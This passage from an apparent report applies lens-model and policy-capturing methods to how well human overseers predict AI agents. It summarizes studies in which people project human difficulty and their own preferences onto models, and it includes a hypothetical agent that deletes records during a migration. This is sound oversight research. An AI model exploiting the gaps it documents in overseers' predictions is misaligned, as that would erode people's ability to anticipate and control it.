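This similarity is 1 if the two sets of coefficients have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. It ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini, and neither a model's price nor its general benchmark scores explained the differences. GPT-5.4-mini had also coded the cases, which might have raised its score, but Grok 4.1 Fast did equally well. When Weller and Barkett described the court's weights in the prompt, GPT-5.4-nano's similarity rose by 0.91.

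They repeated the comparison with five models and a set of old German credit decisions, using 20 cues such as loan duration and employment. No model's similarity to the bank exceeded 0.06, and the models' accuracy was only 44 to 54 percent on a balanced set. But the cues predicted the models' decisions with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for the bank's own decisions. A formula using the 20 cues would therefore have predicted the models much better than an overseer who expected them to decide like a loan officer. The models' AUROCs may be high partly because the profiles gave them little else to react to, whereas a real case file contains much more.

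Telling a model about its weights did not reliably correct them. After being told that it approved too few applicants, Grok 4.1 Fast raised its approval rate from 37.5 percent to 99.5 percent.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, altered cues directly instead of relying on regression alone. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios and tested 13 models. In one test, two sources disagreed, for example about which cabinet held a binder. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports, the other in four of eight. In separate requests, they asked the model which source had the better record and which claim had better support. They then swapped the two records, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much more often the model chose a claim when its source had the better record. They altered other cues similarly. The table gives results for five models on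 the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios, with effects in percentage points.

| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of separate rather than shared evidence | Effect of the order in the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | −43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | −2.3 |
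| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

All five models could identify the more reliable source almost perfectly. But Qwen3.8-27B ignored that information entirely, while GPT-6 Sol followed it every time. The order of the claims influenced Qwen3.5-27B much more, and it tended to favor whichever came last. So even if an overseer has checked that a model can recognize an unreliable source, they can't assume the model will discount what that source reports.

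The weights also changed with how the facts were presented. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts just before the final question, the effect of swapping the records on Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points. When they arranged the facts as a ledger and added a general rule for weighing evidence, the effect reached 64.4 points. The same changes never raised the effect above 0.6 points on a smaller Qwen model.

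In exact reruns, the models changed only 0.4 to 1.4 percent of their answers, so chance doesn't explain these changes. Adding irrelevant text of similar length as a sham treatment didn't increase the effect of the records on Qwen3.5-27B, so the longer prompt doesn't explain that increase. But the sham did cut the effect of text order on that model from 41.8 to 16.0 points. Without it, a researcher would have attributed too much of that improvement to the restated facts. If the firm changes its prompt template, it should estimate the weights again.

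Researchers studying a human judge see only the cues and the judgment, but they can also record the internal states that a language model computes as it processes text, if its weights are public. Laubrock therefore split the judge's half of the lens into two lenses in series, one from the cues to the model's internal representation and one from that representation to the answer. To measure what a model represents, Laubrock trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the correct answer from the internal states.

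The main task was to tell whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Laubrock tested six base models and their post-trained versions, which had been trained further to act as assistants. The measure was d′, which is 0 at chance and negative when a judge ranks the texts the wrong way round. On the chat messages, the probes reached a median of 1.35. When the post-trained models were given the same plain prompt as the base models, their answers scored between −0.81 and 0.28. The models contained information that distinguished the texts, but their answers either didn't reflect it or reversed it.

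The 34 text properties help explain this. In four of the post-trained models, the match between how the properties actually related to authorship and how they related to the models' answers ranged from −0.61 to −0.49. These models tended to treat long words and nouns as signs of AI, although the AI messages in this set had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary. Laubrock warns that this part of the analysis is correlational, so it shows which properties vary with the answers but not which ones cause them.

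Post-training can also make a model's answers better match what it represents internally. Several base models were poor at judging negated statements, such as one that a certain city is not in China, although probes could read the truth from their internal states almost perfectly. Their answers were much better after post-training. An auditor who finds that a model represents a fact therefore still has to check whether its answers reflect that fact, and check again after the vendor retrains it. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

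### The linear objection

The regression describes how the AI system's behavior varied with the twenty cues over the sampled cases, and the unexplained variation shows how incomplete that description is. It does not describe how the network computes its behavior, which involves billions of parameters rather than a weighted sum of twenty cues.

A linear model sometimes predicts an AI system's judgments surprisingly well. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) reports that, in conditions the researchers hadn't used for fitting, a linear combination of cues explained 76 to 87 percent of the variance in the judgments of three models that process both images and text. A bilinear version, which lets the cues multiply each other, did no better.

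Zhang and colleagues likewise found that including interactions between cues barely improved predictions for the Qwen models. But Claude Opus 4.7 showed an interaction of about 38 percentage points between a source's record and the independence of the evidence. The record's effect on its behavior depended heavily on whether the reports came from separate observations, and simply adding the cues' separate effects would not capture this.

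Part of the unexplained variance is noise in the criterion. In the earlier example with ten runs per job, no formula could explain more than about 70 percent of the variance in the measured deletion rates. If the firm's regression has a predictability of 0.6, it explains 36 percent. About 30 percent is sampling noise, and the other 34 percent comes from cues that combine nonlinearly or that nobody coded. The researcher can distinguish these last two sources by fitting a more flexible model to the same cues. If it predicts left-out cases better, the linear form was the problem. If it doesn't, important cues are probably missing.

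Missing cues can be very hard to find. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examines 12 coding tasks that no agent solved, though each needed only small changes to a single file. Of 90 task features, five differed significantly between these tasks and 25 similar ones that every agent solved, which is about as many as chance would produce. The best agent found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in ten. In one case, the agent tried to stop a value from changing, but the correct fix was to let it change and keep the program from saving it.

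## Measuring what overseers rely on

Researchers measure the judgment half of the lens with policy capturing. They fit the same regression used to describe the agent, but with the overseer's predictions in place of the outcomes.

### Capturing one overseer's policy

Suppose the insurance firm gives its engineer a hundred past jobs whose outcomes she doesn't know. For each job she reads the cues and states the probability that the agent will fail. A researcher then fits

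Y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ + e

where Y is her prediction, the Xs are the values of the k cues, and e is the part of her prediction that the cues don't explain. Each b shows how much her prediction changes when that cue rises by one unit and the others stay the same. If the b for the number of tables is 0.02, an extra table raises her predicted chance of failure by two percentage points. Standardizing the cues and the predictions puts the weights on a common scale, so that the researcher can compare cues with different units. (Researchers long used "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis" as synonyms, according to the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* (2022), though they now distinguish the two.)

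A drawback of standardized weights is that they depend on the set of cases. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) describes an experiment in which 14 people judged cases under three patterns of overlap between the cues. The raw weights stayed about the same, but the standardized weights and simple correlations changed. To check whether its engineer judges this year's jobs the way she judged last year's, the firm should compare the raw weights.

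Counting only the statistically significant weights can miss cues that she used, as Beckstead (2007) warns in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*. In one of his examples, a judge rated 30 cases with six cues, and one cue with a standardized weight of about 0.30 narrowly missed statistical significance. With so few cases, the test had only a 42 percent chance of detecting a weight of that size.

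Beckstead also reexamines a 1978 study of seven livestock judges, who rated the breeding quality of young sows. For the average judge, about ten of the 11 cues were statistically significant in 128 ratings of written descriptions, compared with about one in 16 ratings from photographs. The original researchers attributed this difference to the way the cues overlapped in real animals. But many cues had larger estimated effects with the photographs than with the descriptions, and the small number of photograph ratings can explain why so few were significant.

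Each overseer needs a separate regression, because averaging the predictions first can produce a policy nobody has. If half of a firm's overseers go only by how hard a job looks and the other half only by how many steps it has, the averaged predictions will depend equally on both cues. Averaging also cancels out much of the individual inconsistency. If ten overseers share one policy and each has a consistency of 0.80 with independent errors, their averaged predictions have a consistency of 0.97.

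*Flesh on the bones* (Kaufmann, 2009) illustrates the danger of relying on aggregated data with a 1950 analysis of American states. States with more immigrants had higher literacy (a correlation of 0.5), although immigrants themselves were slightly less literate than natives (−0.1). The state-level correlation was positive because immigrants tended to settle in states where natives were more literate. Averaging across judges is fine once each judge's policy has been specified, and a report should then give the spread as well as the mean.

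### Yes-or-no predictions

Some overseers answer only yes or no when asked whether they expect a failure. The researcher can then fit a logistic regression, whose weights describe changes in the log-odds of a yes, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a yes to the chance of a no. One more table therefore changes the chance of a yes a lot when the engineer is undecided and hardly at all when she is nearly sure. The constant b₀ also reflects her caution. Two engineers who see the same risks can answer differently if one says yes above a 20 percent chance of failure and the other above 50 percent.

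Another good reason to ask for probabilities is that yes-or-no answers lower the correlations. Suppose the engineer's private estimates follow a bell curve and would have an achievement of 0.37. If she says yes to the riskiest half of the jobs, her achievement drops to about 0.30. If she says yes to only the riskiest 5 percent, it drops to about 0.18, although she knows just as much.

As with the agent, the regression doesn't show how the engineer reaches her predictions. Beckstead discusses a 2001 study in which Dhami and Harries fitted two kinds of model to 100 decisions by medical practitioners. The logistic regressions suggested that the practitioners used about three cues on average, while a simple rule of thumb suggested about one. The two counts are based on different criteria, so they don't show which model is closer to how the practitioners thought.

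### What people say they rely on

It would be much quicker to ask the engineer for her weights, for instance by having her divide 100 points among the cues. But in most older studies, people's stated weights matched their captured weights poorly, and people claimed to use more cues than the regressions detected. Part of the difference in the number of cues may be an artifact, because researchers often counted only statistically significant cues as used.

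People seem to be better at recognizing their own policies than at stating them. In two studies by Reilly and Doherty, 7 of 11 students in the first and 35 of 77 in the second picked out their own policy from a set that included other people's. However, Reilly and Doherty had replaced the nonsignificant weights with zeros, and most of the students said they used the zeros as clues.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides direct evidence on how people judge AI systems, though the participants rated responses and did not predict behavior. It uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people first said how important seven attributes of AI responses, such as factuality, safety and helpfulness, were to them. They then rated responses from 21 language models, and the analysis included 29,347 of those responses. Up to four models answered each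 opening prompt, which allowed comparisons between responses to the same request. Chen and colleagues computed 12 features of each response. Seven were meant to approximate the attributes in the survey, and the other five, including length, were not in the survey.

Length had the largest weight. A response one standard deviation longer received 5.6 more points on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.7 points for relevance to the prompt and almost none for cautious wording. People who said an attribute mattered more to them gave the corresponding text feature only 0.09 points more weight on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

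Most of the text features were poor measures of the attributes. For example, the density of numbers and capitalized words hardly tracked whether people found a response factual. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' impressions of each model, the average difference rose to 0.93 points. People who said they valued an attribute did tend to reward the models that others saw as strong on it.

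Specific remarks were a better guide to how much length affected people's ratings. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. A firm that wants self-reports from its overseers should probably ask about concrete features, such as whether a longer plan reassures them. PRISM participants also tended to see longer responses as more factual, so an engineer who says she looks for thorough plans may partly be responding to their length.

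The study also shows why policy capturing needs many cases per person. Participants differed in how much they weighted length, and these differences seemed stable. But half of the participants had six conversations or fewer, and across the features, weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations correlated at only 0.02 on average with weights from the other half. The reasons people gave for their choices were much more repeatable, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76. With so few cases, a self-report will look more reliable than a captured weight whether or not the self-report is true.

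### The lens model equation

Once a researcher has one regression for the agent and another for the overseer, she can break the overseer's achievement into parts. The psychologist Ledyard Tucker gave the lens model equation its standard form in 1964:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

| Term | Name | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r_a | Achievement | How closely the overseer's predictions track what the agent does |
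| R_e | Predictability | How well a weighted sum of the cues reproduces what the agent does |
| R_s | Consistency | How well a weighted sum of the cues reproduces the overseer's predictions |
| G | Matching | How closely those two weighted sums agree across the cases |
| C | Residual agreement | How closely the parts that the two sums leave unexplained agree |

The equation holds because each regression splits its variable into a part that the cues reproduce and a remainder that is uncorrelated with every cue. Neither remainder can therefore correlate with the cue-based part of the other variable. That leaves the agreement between the two cue-based parts, which is the first term of the equation, and the agreement between the two remainders, which is the second. The square roots measure how large the remainders are, so C matters little if the cues explain nearly all the variation in either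 the agent's behavior or the overseer's predictions.

The split is exact for ordinary linear regression, even when the predictions are only zeros and ones, but not if the researcher instead uses the fitted probabilities from a logistic regression.

### An example with two cues

Suppose the firm codes only two cues. Human difficulty is how hard an experienced person would find the job. The number of unchecked steps is how many steps the agent takes without a test or a person verifying the result. The cues are uncorrelated, and the researcher has standardized them along with the failure rates and the predictions. These are the weights, which are invented:

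| | Human difficulty | Unchecked steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's failures | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Engineer's predictions | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The agent fails mostly where its errors can go unnoticed, whereas the engineer expects it to fail on jobs that people find hard. Because the cues are uncorrelated, the terms are easy to calculate:

R_e = √(0.1² + 0.7²) = 0.71

R_s = √(0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.76

G = (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.71 × 0.76) = 0.52

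If C is zero, her achievement is 0.52 × 0.71 × 0.76 = 0.28. If C is 0.2, the second term adds 0.2 × 0.71 × 0.65 = 0.09, and her achievement is 0.37.

The firm can now estimate what each possible improvement would be worth, assuming that the other terms stay the same.

| Change | Achievement if C = 0 | Achievement if C = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| She applies her policy with perfect consistency | 0.37 | 0.37 |
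| The cues predict failure perfectly, but her matching is no better | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| She weights the two cues equally | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| She weights the cues in the right proportions | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| She uses the right proportions with perfect consistency | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Better weights help her much more than greater consistency. Even the crude change of weighting both cues equally raises G to 0.80 and helps more than perfect consistency would. The first term is a product, so raising its smallest factor to 1 brings the largest gain, and her smallest factor is G. An overseer with a G of 0.95 and a consistency of 0.60 would gain more from greater consistency.

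If C is 0.2, perfect consistency doesn't make her predictions more accurate. Predicting exactly from the two cues leaves her no room to use anything else she knows, and in this example that loss cancels the benefit of consistency. The same trade-off arises if the firm replaces her with a model of the judge, a formula fitted to her own predictions.

Her consistency of 0.76 also has two possible explanations. She may give different answers to identical jobs, or she may steadily use something the weighted sum misses, such as a third cue or a combination of the two cues. The researcher can tell these apart by showing her some jobs twice, as a study of nuclear medicine physicians did with 60 repeated cases. The two cues leave 42 percent of the variance in her predictions unexplained. If her first and second answers correlate at 0.6, about 40 percent of the variance is noise, and a checklist or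 more time per case might help. If they correlate at 0.9, only 10 percent is noise, so most of the unexplained variance is stable and the researcher should find out what she is responding to.

### Averages from other fields

Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) gathers the terms of the equation from 78 works from 1954 to 2006. It covers 259 task environments, meaning tasks or experimental conditions in which people made judgments. The average environment had 19 judges, who each made 88 judgments. The journal version, published under the same title in 2008, covers 249 environments from 86 papers, according to its abstract. The averages below come from the working paper.

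| | All 259 environments | More than three cues | The engineer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Achievement | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.28 or 0.37 |
| Matching | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Consistency | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Predictability | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Residual agreement | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0 or 0.2 |

The engineer's consistency is close to average, but her matching is poor. Judges matched the environment better with two or three cues (0.88) than with more than three (0.71). Real overseers nearly always have more than three cues, so 0.71 is the fairer standard.

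The overall achievement of 0.55 is probably too high a standard, because in most of the environments people could learn over several blocks of trials. In the 67 environments where they couldn't, achievement averaged 0.44 (0.41 in the journal version, according to Kaufmann). All of these studies predate modern language models, so a firm can use the averages for comparison but can't assume that overseers of AI agents would reach them.

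The average C of 0.05 may be too low, because many experimental papers didn't report C and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero in those cases. They considered this reasonable given how the experimenters had generated the data. C averaged 0.03 when the experimenters supplied the cue values, but 0.13 when the judges had to work them out or find the cues themselves. An engineer who reads through an agent's plan has to do the same, so the coded cues may well miss more of what goes into her predictions.

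Measurement error also pulls these correlations down. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, examined 49 tasks from 31 studies, all without feedback or opportunities to learn. Their corrections included one for the loss that comes from splitting a continuous scale into two categories, and one for unreliable measurement:

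corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the judgments × reliability of the criterion)

Correcting for measurement error raised average achievement from 0.39 to 0.45, matching from 0.63 to 0.77, consistency from 0.77 to 0.85, and predictability from 0.73 to 0.81. Achievement differed more between fields than it did before and after the correction. Uncorrected achievement averaged 0.22 in psychology, where several tasks involved predicting violence, and 0.50 in business.

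Correcting for an unreliable criterion makes sense for AI agents. With ten runs per job, the highest achievement anyone could expect in the earlier example was 0.84. If the engineer's 0.28 came from such data, the correlation between her predictions and the agent's true failure rates would be 0.28 / 0.84 = 0.33. Kaufmann and colleagues did not correct objective outcomes because they assumed that such outcomes contain little error. That assumption would be wrong for an agent the firm had run only once per job.

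Correcting for the judge's unreliability is harder to justify if the firm wants to know how well its engineer predicts, because her inconsistency is part of her performance and affects the firm every night. Kaufmann and colleagues also had to borrow or assume many of the reliabilities, including a value of 0.90 for judges in fields without published figures, so their corrected averages are approximate.

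### What the equation leaves out

The equation breaks down a correlation, which ignores whether someone's predictions are too high or too low overall. The psychologist Thomas Stewart therefore brought a skill score from weather forecasting into lens model analysis:

skill = r_a² − (r_a − s_p/s_o)² − ((m_p − m_o)/s_o)²

Here m_p and s_p are the mean and standard deviation of the predictions, and m_o and s_o are those of the outcomes. A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and someone who always forecasts the average outcome has a skill of 0. The second term penalizes predictions with the wrong spread, and the third penalizes predictions that are too high or too low on average.

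Suppose the agent's failure rates average 30 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points. The engineer's predictions average 40 percent with the same standard deviation, and her achievement is 0.37. Her skill is 0.14 − 0.40 − 0.25 = −0.51, so the firm would do better to assume a 30 percent chance of failure for every job. If she stopped overestimating, her skill would still be −0.26, because her predictions vary too much given how weakly they correlate with the actual failure rates. The best standard deviation for her predictions is 0.37 × 20, or about 7 points, which would raise her skill to 0.14 if she also stopped overestimating.

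Even the skill score treats a missed failure and a false alarm of the same size as equally bad. The lens model equation has this assumption built in, and Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that it may not suit real settings. It doesn't suit the insurance firm, which loses far more from a deletion than from an unnecessary approval.

An overseer can have high matching with the wrong weights. If human difficulty and unchecked steps correlated at 0.8, the very different weights in the example would give a matching of 0.93. The engineer would seem to understand the agent until the firm took on jobs that were hard but well checked. In practice, though, overlap between cues doesn't seem to help people. In the working paper, matching was lower where cues overlapped, even after Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for the number of cues, though that result was weaker under a different regression method.

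Finally, a high C may look like intuition but only reflect a cue that the researcher left out. Suppose the age of the records is unrelated to the other two cues and has a weight of 0.3 in both the agent's failures and the engineer's predictions. Leaving it out produces a C of 0.2. Including it lowers C to about zero and raises R_e to 0.77, R_s to 0.82 and G to 0.59. The engineer's achievement is 0.37 either way.

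The missing cue can also be the date. If the vendor improves the agent in March and the engineer hears about it, she will become more optimistic as failures become rarer, and the two remainders will correlate. A positive C can also arise by chance, since its standard error with a hundred jobs is about 0.10. Before crediting the engineer with special insight, the researcher can ask her what she noticed about the jobs where both remainders were large and in the same direction.

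## Human difficulty and the overseer's own choices as cues

The engineer would find the migration tedious but easy, and she may take that as a sign that the agent will manage it. If she couldn't match a record, she would stop and ask someone, so she may expect the agent to do the same. Both are examples of projection, which means predicting an AI system's behavior from what people, or the judge personally, would find hard or would choose. Projection is an obvious approach for someone who knows a lot about people and little about the system. Several experiments show how much weight people give to these cues, but few also measured their validity on the same cases.

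### Projecting difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) measured both in an experiment in *Human Learning about AI*. They took 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test and defined each problem's difficulty as the percentage of adult test-takers who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave every problem once to ChatGPT 3.5, which answered 82 percent correctly. They then paid 911 people to try ten problems each and state the chance that ChatGPT had solved them.

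When a problem was ten points harder for people, the participants' predictions fell by 3.2 points on average. ChatGPT's success rate fell by about one point, which was not statistically significant. As correlations, the cue weight was about −0.35 and the cue validity about −0.04. With a single cue, the first term of the lens model equation is the product of these two, so relying on difficulty added less than 0.02 to the participants' achievement. They expected ChatGPT to solve about 90 percent of the easiest problems and 65 percent of the hardest, but it solved about 80 percent at every level. These figures pool all participants' predictions.

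Another 222 people predicted how a randomly chosen person had done on the same problems. Their predictions fell by 6.6 points for every ten points of difficulty, about twice as steeply as the predictions for ChatGPT. This may be because the participants thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics than most people, and hard problems trouble a very good student less. Among the tenth of participants with the highest opinion of the human test-takers, predictions fell by 3.5 points, almost the same as for ChatGPT. People seem to have treated ChatGPT roughly like a person who is very good at mathematics, so the smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean that they expect difficulty to affect AI only half as much as people.

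Difficulty also affects what people conclude from a single success or failure. Suppose a strong student solves 98 percent of easy problems and 50 percent of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80 percent and 10 percent. The weak student is ten times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy problem (20 percent against 2), but less than twice as likely to fail a hard one (90 against 50). Failing an easy problem is therefore much stronger evidence of a weak student than failing a hard one, but the same inference may be wrong for an AI system that finds different things easy.

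Dreyfuss and Raux's participants reasoned this way about ChatGPT. After seeing it fail one problem, they lowered their forecast for another, and they lowered it more if the failed problem was easy for people. The fitted slope implies that forecasts were about five percentage points lower after the easy failures in the experiment than after the hard ones. After a success, forecasts were about 13 points higher if the solved problem was hard rather than easy.

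Such beliefs can lead to bad decisions. In a further experiment, 117 people assigned problems either to a person or to an AI. People solved 78 percent of an easy set and 23 percent of a hard set, while the AI solved 66 percent of both, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. Participants made 60 practice choices and learned after each one whether their pick had succeeded. Even so, 34 percent of those with a named, chatty AI ended up giving it everything, compared with 15 percent of those with a plain "black box". In the chatty group, 55 percent found the best policy, compared with 73 percent in the black box group. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the difference to weaker projection onto the black box, though a name and a friendly manner could also have raised trust directly.

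They also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions on a public website. They showed 905 current or expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. Half of the participants saw misunderstandings that a reasonable person might make and half saw stranger ones, though other parents had rated the answers as equally useless. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food.

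The strange errors lowered people's estimates of Dewey's performance by 80 percent more than the reasonable ones did. Of the parents who saw the strange errors, 39 percent chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49 percent of the others. 1.3 percent went on to use Dewey, compared with 3.3 percent of the others, but these are small numbers, about six people and 15.

So people gave the strangeness of an error considerable weight. The validity of this cue is less clear. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that users rated most of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so a few strange errors didn't mean that it was a poor chatbot. But a sample of one chatbot can't show that strange errors are uninformative in general. Testing that would require comparing many chatbots to see whether those with stranger errors also fail more often.

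ChatGPT 3.5 is long obsolete, so the validity of −0.04 is out of date. The weight people gave the cue may well still hold, since it describes them and not the model.

### Generalizing from one answer to the next

An overseer who has watched an agent do one task has to infer how it will do on the next. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such generalizations, using questions from 79 tasks in areas as different as law and arithmetic. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate.

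For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise anything, so Vafa and colleagues concentrated on pairs that were likely to produce a change. They trained several models to predict, from the text of both questions, whether people would revise. The best, a small language model called BERT, reached an AUROC of 0.81 on 492 new pairs, compared with 0.60 for a formula that used only whether the first answer was correct. People evidently generalize regularly enough that a researcher can capture this part of their policy too, at least for people as a group. BERT's predictions also suggest that people revise more often after a wrong answer (46 percent of pairs) than after a right one (32 percent).

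Vafa and colleagues then asked whether stronger models do better on the questions people would choose to give them. They scored eight models by how well people's beliefs, as estimated by BERT, matched the models' answers. GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569, for a user who relies on a model whenever success seems more likely than not. It scored worst, at 0.379, for a cautious user who requires 99 percent confidence, while the much weaker Alpaca 7B scored best, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people can become overconfident in large models after a short interaction.

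The reversal is interesting but very small. At the 99 percent threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people trust a model's wrong answers. These scores imply that average confidence in wrong answers is a little over 60 percent for both models, and only a point or two higher for GPT-4 than for the other. With 500 sampled pairs and beliefs that come from BERT rather than from people, a gap that small could easily be an accident. All eight models are also obsolete. It is still possible for a model that fails less often to do more damage if people stop expecting it to fail.

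People may also expect an AI to be equally good at everything. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) studied this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. They had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After every set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI. Those who received no feedback rated the AI 3.0 points above themselves on average, but other people only 0.8 points above.

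Other participants learned the true scores after every set. They adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets, but they still rated a high-scoring AI about 0.6 points above a high-scoring person. The researchers had matched the AI's accuracy to the person's on each topic, so participants were giving weight to the label "AI" when it had almost no validity. Participants also expected the AI's ability to vary less between topics than a person's. An overseer with this expectation may never look for the topic in which a system is weak.

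Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human Control Redressed*, directly compared how well people predict humans and an AI in a game where the player has to land a spaceship. People predicted the AI's landings less accurately than those of human players, and they overestimated how well they could predict the AI. As in the trivia study, the AI is now outdated, but the result fits the idea that people's knowledge of other people carries over poorly to AI.

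### Projecting choices

Difficulty only matters when a task has a right answer. When an agent finds two records that probably belong to the same customer, whether it should merge them depends on how much risk the firm accepts. In such cases, an overseer has to predict what the agent will prefer, and she knows her own preference best.

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) tested such predictions in January 2025 with 300 people in the United States. The participants first made nine economic choices for real money. They then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot that had been given the same problems and told to decide on behalf of a busy user. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10 percent of the true average. The participants didn't know that the chatbot was GPT-4o.

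| Problem | People's own choice | Prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice | Relative accuracy | Self-projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens wagered out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Tokens wagered out of 200, with a 50% chance of 2.5 times as many | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Tokens in 60 days that are worth 150 in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
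| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Tokens given out of 300 | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Tokens given out of 100, if the stranger gets double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Tokens given out of 100, if the stranger gets half | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess (0 to 100) | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

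The average prediction was close to the average human choice in every problem and far from what GPT-4o did. People expected it to be about as generous as they were, for instance, when it gave away nearly twice as much. He and colleagues call this anthropomorphic projection and measure it by

relative accuracy = 1 − |P − Y| / ( |P − Y| + |P − X| )

where P is the average prediction, Y is GPT-4o's average choice and X is the average human choice. The result is 1 if people predict GPT-4o perfectly and 0 if they predict exactly what people would choose. It never exceeded 0.20. One flaw is that the measure ignores direction. In the first problem, people predicted that GPT-4o would wager more than they did, when in fact it wagered much less. A value of 0.15 makes it look as though they had partly anticipated the difference.

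The last column measures self-projection, people's tendency to predict that GPT-4o will choose as they did. It is the slope from regressing people's predictions on their own choices within each problem. In the eight problems with numerical answers, people whose own choice was ten units above average made predictions 3.5 to 4.9 units above average. People who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma predicted a cooperation rate 15 points higher than those who didn't. Since GPT-4o's average choice is the same no matter who predicts it, a participant's own choice had no validity as a cue in these comparisons.

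Participants might have just repeated their earlier answers from memory. To check, He and colleagues also asked them to predict a choice they hadn't faced themselves, which was how many of 200 tokens to give away. Participants' own generosity in each of the other giving problems explained 10 to 18 percent of the variance in these predictions, while their wagers explained at most 4 percent. People seem to project traits such as generosity, not just particular numbers.

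He and colleagues combine the two tendencies in one model. A person's prediction is

ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × AI's bias

where the bias is the difference between the AI's choice and the average human choice. The self-projection slope estimates ρ, and relative accuracy estimates r. Someone with accurate beliefs would have a ρ of 0 and an r of 1. If people merely took a weighted average of their own choice and the AI's true choice, ρ and r would add up to 1, but the sums ranged from 0.28 to 0.60.

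A low r can make a better system more harmful. Suppose a user's loss is the square of the distance between the choice made and the ideal one, and she loses 1 on average with a standard choice. If she relied on an AI whose choices are always 7 units off, she would lose 49. With an r of 0.15, she expects the AI to be only 1.05 units off and expects to lose 1.10, so she sticks with the standard choice. The vendor then improves the AI so that it is 6 units off. She now expects to lose 0.81, so she lets the AI decide and loses 36.

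In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted the average choices of other people instead. Self-projection was similar, with the slopes for GPT-4o averaging 87 percent of those for people. But the average predictions were much more accurate. When asked how much others would give away out of 100 tokens, participants predicted 23.9, and the true figure was 20.1. For GPT-4o, participants had predicted 31.7, and the true figure was 48.9. The same habit is fairly harmless when the target is another person. (The two groups differed in age and other respects, so the comparison is only approximate.)

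He and colleagues found no evidence that more experienced AI users made more accurate predictions or projected substantially less. People who spent longer on their predictions didn't project substantially less either. Participants in the first experiment used generative AI on two days a week on average. Experience may not have helped because people who ask a chatbot for advice seldom write down beforehand what it will recommend, so they rarely test their predictions.

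The gaps between GPT-4o's choices and people's were found in a model from 2024, and a newer model may behave more as people expect. But He and colleagues think self-projection is likely to persist, because people with different preferences will make different predictions about the same system, however well it behaves.

However, their slopes compare different people on one problem, not one person's predictions across many cases. The engineer's own choices could still be a valid cue across many jobs. If both she and the agent are more likely to stop and ask when more data is at stake, her choices will correlate with the agent's, even if the agent stops much less often than she does overall. Her achievement could then be high but her skill score poor, because she would expect the agent to stop more often than it does.

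### How valid human difficulty is today

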